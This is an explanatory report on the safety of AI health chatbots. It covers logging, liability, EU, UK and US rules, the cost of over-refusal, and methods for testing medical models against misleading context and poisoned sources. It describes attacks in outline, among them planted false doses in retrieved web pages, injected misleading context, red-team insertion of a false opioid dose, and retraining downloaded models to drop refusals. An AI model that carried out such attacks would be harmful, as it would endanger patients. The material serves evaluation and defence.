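- To reduce harm, companies should use vetted sources for health answers. Social platforms should label AI-generated health content and keep it from spreading widely until experts have checked it. Users should consult original sources, although the team acknowledges that most people are poorly equipped to judge them.
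- For accountability, lawmakers should extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. The US should also remove any immunity for harmful AI health content under Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

It would be difficult to hold back AI-generated health content until experts have checked it because, as DeVerna and colleagues themselves say, nobody can review it as fast as AI produces it. Unreliable detectors would also delay accurate posts. Giving patients access to their own conversations is much easier.

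#### What should a log contain?

To reconstruct a bad answer, an investigator needs a log of the question, the reply, the model version, the operator's instructions, the memories the system used, and the result of each filter. The log should also include a copy of each retrieved page as it appeared at the time. Without those copies, the investigator would find nothing wrong with the page if an attacker had corrected a false dose on his website after the harm was done.

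Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they may contain questions about abortion, addiction or an abusive partner. A court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with *The New York Times*, according to Rescorla. An operator can keep the technical record separate from the conversation, limit who can open either, and delete both after a fixed period. Deleting them too soon would remove the records needed to investigate harm, some of which takes months to appear.

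#### Sharing reports

A shared database can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could see. Suppose three clinics in different cities each treat one person who stopped taking metformin after consulting a chatbot. Each clinic might assume its patient had misunderstood, but the database could show that all three answers cited the same web page. Other companies could then block the page without reading anyone's conversation.

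Reports of this kind can't measure how often harm occurs, because many cases go unreported and publicity prompts more reports. A rival could also file false reports to get an accurate page blocked, as harassers do with social media posts, so somebody has to check the evidence before companies act. DeVerna and colleagues also warn that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as harm. Reports from patients and doctors therefore need to reach the database directly.

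### Can safeguards stop a determined user?

Rescorla argues that preventing sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical. They can download a capable model, run it without filters and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, with little loss of ability. Versions that refuse almost nothing are already easy to find, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Better safeguards on commercial chatbots would at most push these users to slightly weaker models on computers they have to pay for.

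Rescorla therefore recommends focusing on the harm that follows. He favours verifiable provenance for countering disinformation, which means using digital signatures to show who published something. A health agency could sign its videos so that viewers could recognise an imitation. Few devices and almost no browsers support such signatures yet, and a signature does not prove that a claim is true.

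One argument for safeguards is that most people who misuse a chatbot aren't sophisticated, and some will give up if misuse takes more effort. Rescorla accepts a version of this argument for sexual images made without consent. He expects that mainstream platforms could make such images much harder to produce, and reduce their number, by enforcing their rules effectively. But he also cites research suggesting that when one large deepfake site closed, the activity moved to other sites and didn't decline overall.

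How much deterrence helps depends partly on how many people each attacker can hurt. In an invented example, 950 casual attackers and 50 determined ones try to misuse a chatbot, and its refusals deter 70% of the casual attackers and none of the determined ones. If each attacker is stalking one person, the refusals protect 665 of the 1,000 victims. If the attackers are instead spreading a false cure, and the casual ones reach 10 readers each while the determined ones reach 10,000, the refusals prevent 6,650 of 509,500 exposures, or about 1%. With similar numbers, refusals would prevent a much larger share of the harm from stalking than from organised disinformation.

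### Who has to act?

No single party can provide all of these safeguards.

| Party | What it is best placed to do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist manipulation; verify operators and cut off dishonest ones | Control downloaded copies, or see what happens to a clinic's patients |
| Deploying organisation | Choose sources, limit actions, keep logs and arrange human review | Repair the underlying model |
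| Social platform | Remove abuse, detect coordinated accounts and decide appeals | See the private chat in which someone prepared the abuse |
| Regulator | Require records and outside access, investigate, and fine companies | Catch each attack as it happens |

One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it develops models and runs ChatGPT. Where the roles are separate, a clinic can blame the developer for a dangerous answer while the developer blames the clinic's instructions. The organisation that offers the chatbot to patients should have to investigate first, because it chose the model and can see the whole configuration. The developer should have to help, since it may be the only one that can explain or correct the model's behaviour.

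### What does the law require in December 2026?

#### The EU's AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The Act already banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI, which might cover an operator who sets up a chatbot to mislead patients. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Since then, makers of generative systems that were on the market before August have also had to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

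EU lawmakers have postponed the strictest duties, which are for high-risk systems. These will apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, from August 2028. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that the duty to keep automatic logs has been postponed to the same dates. Asking a general-purpose assistant about a rash doesn't usually make it high-risk, so these duties may never cover many of the conversations in which patients seek advice.

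#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including illegal content and harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Facebook and TikTok already have these duties. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

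The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search, and it isn't settled how far the duties extend to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. They expect the assessment to matter for public health either way, because it covers how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. This would partly meet DeVerna and colleagues' demand for outside scrutiny, but they say platforms have fallen well short of complying with the existing access rules.

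Chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU generally escape this tier, even if they specialise in medical advice.

#### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to search engines and to services where people share content. Both have had to reduce illegal content since March 2025, and those that children are likely to use must also protect children from some legal but harmful material, including bullying (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*).

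A chatbot can fall under the Act if it searches the web or lets users share its answers, but can fall outside it if it does neither, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The regulator, Ofcom, could therefore investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, but couldn't investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. On 8 December, the government opened a consultation on closing this gap and plans to introduce regulations in 2027. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

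The planned change concerns illegal content. A false claim that garlic can replace antibiotics is usually legal, so even after the change, the Act would do little to protect an adult who receives it from a chatbot.

#### US medical-device rules

Under US law, whether software is a medical device generally depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company that sells a program to diagnose skin cancer may need to show regulators that the program works, but a general assistant can discuss a user's mole without its maker claiming that it diagnoses anything. DeVerna and colleagues say that consumer chatbots fall outside medical-device regulation, professional licensing and malpractice law, even though they often do what people once asked doctors to do. They add that courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. An injured patient may still be able to sue on other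 grounds.

Extending malpractice liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent dangerous answers, but also a reason to refuse health questions altogether, which could hurt patients in other ways.

### What does over-blocking cost?

An attack has to get past every layer of safeguards to succeed, but any one layer can block an honest question. Suppose a chatbot receives 20,000 questions about drugs, 20 of them from people who intend harm. Suppose also that each layer independently misses 10% of the harmful questions and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones.

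| Layers | Harmful requests stopped | Honest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 400 |
| Two | 19.8 | 791 |
| Three | 19.98 | 1,175 |

On average, the third layer stops fewer than 0.2 additional harmful requests and refuses 384 more honest questions. If the layers made the same mistakes, the third would refuse fewer additional honest questions but also add less protection.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together, the system wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from each safeguard's separate results. Many of these requests resembled harmful ones, and the model was old, so a current chatbot would probably refuse far fewer everyday questions. But harmless questions about drugs, sex and self-harm often resemble harmful requests too.

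Refusing to answer a health question can itself be dangerous. Someone who has mixed opioids with alcohol needs to know the signs of an overdose. A teenager asking about emergency contraception has only a few days to act. A person who has hurt themselves may want to know whether the wound needs stitches before they are ready to tell anyone. People without access to care may have no other way to get an answer.

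Over-blocking can also make attackers harder to spot. Rescorla observes that when a chatbot refuses an innocent question, users have a reason to try again with a more persuasive story. A nurse who has learned to make up a story to find out an ordinary dose then looks much like someone attempting a jailbreak.

On social platforms, filters can remove posts by the targets of abuse. Each extra filter can add to the mistakes classifiers already make with dialect, reclaimed slurs and quoted threats. A platform that fears a large fine for missing illegal abuse may choose a stricter threshold. Woodhouse reports that critics of the Online Safety Act see it as a threat to free expression, while others want it strengthened to protect children and deal with AI.

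Operators can reduce these drawbacks by setting different rules for different requests. Refusing to find a private person's home address usually does little harm to an honest user and may save a life. Explaining how to recognise an overdose gives an attacker almost no help, so a chatbot should answer even if the question mentions illegal drugs. Where only part of an answer is risky, the chatbot can give the emergency advice and leave out the rest.

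## How should these systems be tested, and what do current tests miss?

A test that counts only successful attacks can give a good score to a useless chatbot, because one that refuses every question can't be jailbroken. Testers also need to measure how well a system handles ordinary use, such as the share of honest questions a chatbot answers well, and its false-positive rate, which for a chatbot is the share of harmless questions it refuses.

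Invented results for four chatbots show why all three belong in the same report.

| Chatbot | Successful attacks | Honest questions answered well | Honest questions refused | Honest questions answered badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| C | 5% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| D | 5% | 85% | 1% | 14% |

A test that used only attacks would favor A, which never answers anything. Measuring how often each system answers honest questions well rules out A but can't separate C from D, which both score 85%. C refuses most of the remaining questions, while D answers most of them badly. A patient whom C turns away can ask a pharmacist, but one whom D misinforms may not know that she needs to. Moderation tests also need both harmful and harmless examples, which is why HateCheck includes harmless sentences that resemble hate.

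Testers also have to decide how to score a non-answer. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a test built on questions that contain a false statement, models often returned nothing or just repeated the question when the subject was pregnancy, mental health or treatment. A blank answer shouldn't count as a correction, even though it spreads no misinformation.

### Which cases count?

A model that gives a wrong answer during an attack might have got the question wrong anyway, so the attack success rate depends on which questions the testers include. Zhou and colleagues found that misleading context cut average accuracy on MedMisBench from 71.1% to 38.0%. Testers could report any of three figures for this benchmark.

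| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers under attack, as a share of all questions | 62% |
| Right answers that became wrong, as a share of all questions | about 37% |
| Right answers that became wrong, as a share of questions first answered correctly | 51.5% |

*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) defines attack success as one minus accuracy, which would give 62% here. This definition counts the 29% of questions that the models got wrong without an attack as attack successes. Zhou and colleagues report 51.5%, which excludes those questions.

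Counting only the questions a system first answered correctly can skew comparisons between systems, because each is then tested on a different set. In one test by Sakib and colleagues, two medical multi-agent systems answered 77 and 89 of the same 100 cases correctly before the attack. The second system's attack success rate therefore includes at least 12 cases that the first had failed, and those were probably harder. This can make a more accurate system look more vulnerable. Testers can check for this by also comparing the systems on the cases that both got right before the attack.

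Overall accuracy can also hide a successful attack. In another version of MedMisBench, the models received a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false statements supporting the wrong ones. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, about 133 right answers became wrong and 127 wrong answers became right.

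A model can answer the same question differently on another run, so some answers would change even without an attack. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* found that this variation contributes to measured attack success. Testers can estimate it by repeating the questions without the attack. If 6% of correct answers change when the questions are simply repeated and 20% change under attack, the attack probably accounts for about 14 percentage points.

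### How much can a small test show?

ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation in the 90-prompt study of consumer chatbots, but their true failure rate could still be above zero. If each prompt independently elicits disinformation with probability *p*, the chance of getting none in 90 attempts is (1 − *p*)^90. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would therefore get a perfect score 40% of the time. At a true rate of about 3.3%, that chance drops to 5%, which statisticians often use as the cutoff for calling a rate incompatible with the result.

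The attack succeeded in all five runs of the thalidomide advice test on GPT-5. Even if the true success rate *p* were only 48%, the chance of five successes in five runs would be *p*^5, or about 2.5%, which is the cutoff at each end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. The two examples use different cutoffs, so the table gives both.

| Result | True rate with a 5% cutoff | True rate with a 2.5% cutoff |
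|---|---|---|
| No successes in 90 attempts | Up to 3.3% | Up to 4.0% |
| Five successes in five attempts | At least 55% | At least 48% |

Five runs were enough to show that the attack often works, but too few to tell whether it works on a given model half the time or every time.

These limits account only for chance variation among prompts like those in the test. The 90 prompts covered six familiar false claims. If all the prompts about each claim succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to six independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise from 3.3% to 39%. No calculation from these results can show how the system would handle a rumour about a new drug, another language or an attacker who writes better prompts.

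### Ordinary error

Some tests measure how often a system goes wrong when no one is attacking it. One of the best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.32, and the later o3 scored 0.60.

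HealthBench also measures the quality of a model's worst answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores fell by a third in the worst case and that models' behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable. An attacker looks for a model's worst answers, so the worst-case score is more useful than the average for judging misuse.

NOHARM measures potential harm to patients more directly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from real messages in which doctors had asked specialists for advice, changing details to protect patients' privacy. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across these cases, and three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. A system can therefore fail by recommending a dangerous action or by leaving out an essential one.

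Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools made the fewest. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Attack tests often check for a forbidden statement, such as a recommendation for thalidomide, so they could miss an attack that makes a chatbot leave out a warning.

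The team also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, severe harm was possible in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested. But in these cases a doctor had already decided to consult a specialist, so inaction would probably be less dangerous for the everyday questions people ask chatbots. The error rates also describe what could happen if someone followed the advice as a complete plan, not injuries to actual patients. The grading software was strict and often marked advice as missing when an answer only implied it.

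Wu and colleagues made ten more versions of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, and every model did worse on them. Some apparent attack successes may therefore come from the extra text rather than the attacker's argument. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a harmless note of similar length to the same questions.

### Exam questions and patients' questions

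Medical exam questions no longer separate the best systems. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence got the first perfect score on MedQA, a standard set of these questions. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have one right answer, so they don't test how a system responds when a patient leaves out the most important symptom or asks about something that isn't true.

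For *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,012 questions that Google suggests to people who search for commonly prescribed drugs. They classed 16.1% as resting on a false assumption, such as "Why is metformin banned in the US?", and 7.5% as implying something dangerous, such as taking a dog's medicine. They then gave 536 of the clearest examples to ten models, without telling the models to look for a problem. The table shows how often five of the models dealt with the problem properly.

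| Model | False assumption | Dangerous intent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 92% |
| MedGemma 27B | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 76% |
| Meditron 70B | 28% | 18% |

GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, which may have helped its score. Some of the labels are debatable. Xiong and colleagues criticised models for accepting 800 mg of ibuprofen at once, which is above the usual over-the-counter dose but is sometimes prescribed by doctors.

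Nobody in this test was attacking the models, but an attacker could create such questions. If someone spreads a rumour that regulators have banned metformin, worried patients will ask chatbots questions that assume it is true. Questions with false or dangerous assumptions also tended to follow one another, making up 33% of the questions that came after another of the same kind, compared with 21% of those that came after a sound one. A test that asks each question in a new conversation can't show how a chatbot handles such a sequence.

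Google's search suggestions reflect what many people search for, but they are shorter and tidier than patients' own accounts of their illnesses. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which physicians judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patient questions unsafe.

### Adding an attacker

The simplest attack test is a fixed set of hostile prompts. MPIB, MedMisBench and the 90-prompt study all use one. A fixed set is easy to rerun, and testers can use it to compare successive versions of a model. But the prompts don't change when a defence blocks them, and a real attacker would try something else.

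The claim-checking defence that Sakib and colleagues developed failed several times as often against an attacker who could revise their text as it did against fixed attacks.

Both kinds of figure are called attack success rates, so readers can easily compare them by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. For two rates to be comparable, the tests behind them should cover the same range of harmful goals, allow the same number of attempts and define success the same way. A larger sample wouldn't correct for differences in these.

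Expert red teams can find problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set, such as the false opioid dose that Mindgard's testers got into Doctronic's notes for doctors. But because red teams look for failures on purpose, their results can't show how common those failures are. About a third of HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark, comes from doctors who deliberately searched for weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't mean that the system fails as often in everyday use.

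### Testing the product

Most researchers test a model through the developer interface, which is quick and easy to automate, but patients use a finished product with its own instructions, search tools and filters. The same model can score differently inside a product. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Doctors who wrote their own answers scored 43.7.

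Wu and colleagues found a difference in the other direction when they typed about a tenth of their cases into clinical products by hand. The scores were lower than in the automated tests wherever they could compare the two. They ran the two sets of tests at slightly different times, so an update may explain part of the gap. Still, a test of the bare model can evidently be too generous or too harsh. It can also miss a problem entirely, because the links to stem cell clinics that the Simon Fraser University researchers counted would not appear in a test of a model without web search.

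A moderation product includes user reports, reviewers and appeals as well as the classifier, so testers would need to measure how many people see an abusive post before the platform removes it and how long wrongly suspended users wait to get their accounts back. Outsiders can seldom do this, because they would have to post real abuse or obtain the platform's records.

### Who grades the answers?

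Physicians often disagree about whether an answer is good enough. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a single criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% depending on the subject, both between two physicians and between a physician and the model that grades HealthBench.

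Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so a few unusually strict doctors did not cause the disagreement. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree about borderline ones. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving graders more context, although most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

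How closely AI judges agree with doctors or with each other can vary greatly with the task. NOHARM's grading software agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, scoring 0.80 and 0.78 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different AI judges' absolute scores agreed at only 0.04 on a similar scale. The NOHARM software had the narrower job of deciding whether an answer included a particular action, such as ordering a urine test. Physicians had already decided how much harm leaving it out would cause. Dividing the work this way seems safer than asking a model to rate the harm of a whole answer.

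When attacks rarely succeed, even a fairly accurate judge can rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose 2% of one chatbot's answers and 4% of another's are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from each. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's harmless answers, perhaps because they are blunt, but only 1% of the second's, the measured rates are as follows.

| | Truly harmful | Measured as harmful |
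|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 2% | 6.7% |
| Second chatbot | 4% | 4.6% |

A test can rank the more dangerous chatbot as safer if the automated judge misses more of that chatbot's harmful answers. Adding questions would only make testers more confident in the wrong ranking, so people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system.

The test questions can also be faulty. Clinicians reviewed a sample of MedMisBench items with the misleading text added, and they found the official answer still correct in only 84% of reviews. In some of the other cases, a model may have been right to change its answer.

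### From a false answer to a changed belief

A false answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes people more likely to trust false health information. They randomly assigned 477 adults to either a more conversational assistant or a less conversational one, and to one of four ways of checking its answers.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The dialogue was scripted, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век.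 The more conversational version of the assistant greeted people, made small talk and referred back to earlier details. Participants then rated how much they trusted the assistant and how credible its information was.

The conversational style increased trust indirectly, by weakening people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. It didn't make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. A small notice about checking the information had little effect. People who clicked to check the information found it less credible, but when checking was optional, only 61 of 122 people clicked.

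People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the group that had to check gives better evidence that checking itself helps. The experiment included no accurate health advice, so it can't show whether a checking tool would also make people doubt sound answers. It measured trust and credibility after one short exchange, and nobody had to decide anything about their own health.

Yazan (2026) studied people who could use both a chatbot and a web search, and similarly found that a warm style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. If that holds for health questions, the patients most likely to believe a planted claim are also the least likely to check it.

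Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people who had talked to a misleading model trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the effect. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy, but a dishonest operator would have no reason to give that instruction. The misleading conversations had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, so people who came to believe a false claim didn't necessarily pass it on.

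There is less evidence about what patients do next. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 30 of the 63 people who had used a chatbot for health information followed its advice, and 12 cross-checked it. The sample was small, and the survey didn't establish whether the advice was sound. Researchers can't ethically give patients dangerous advice to see whether it harms them, so they will probably have to combine experiments on whether people believe such advice with reports of real cases.

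Testers also need to choose which effects to look for. In their study of public health risks, Zhou and colleagues argue that counting types of bad content, such as misinformation or hate speech, isn't enough to assess harm in real situations. A safety plan for leaving a violent partner might contain no false statements and still be dangerous if the partner can read the victim's phone. A survivor or a domestic violence worker is more likely to notice that danger than a grader with a list of medical facts.

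### Results go out of date

Test results describe a product as it was on a particular date. The audit that found problems with half of chatbots' health answers appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, but it used answers collected in February 2025, as HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two new models for free users, one in March 2026 and one in May. It also reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

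That figure comes from OpenAI's own monitoring of ordinary use. The company didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The figure also doesn't show whether attacks became harder to carry out. Even if everyday answers improve, an update can weaken safeguards, as the Copilot results showed.

Developers need to repeat attack tests after each change to the model, the system prompt, the search tool or the filters. Reusing the same questions makes the results comparable, but a public set becomes less useful once developers train on it. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on their published cases, and it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the ones they had kept private. A private set solves this problem for ordinary questions. For attacks, testers also need to add new methods as people invent them, and to report the old and new results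 separately so that readers don't take a lower score on a harder test as a sign that the product got worse.
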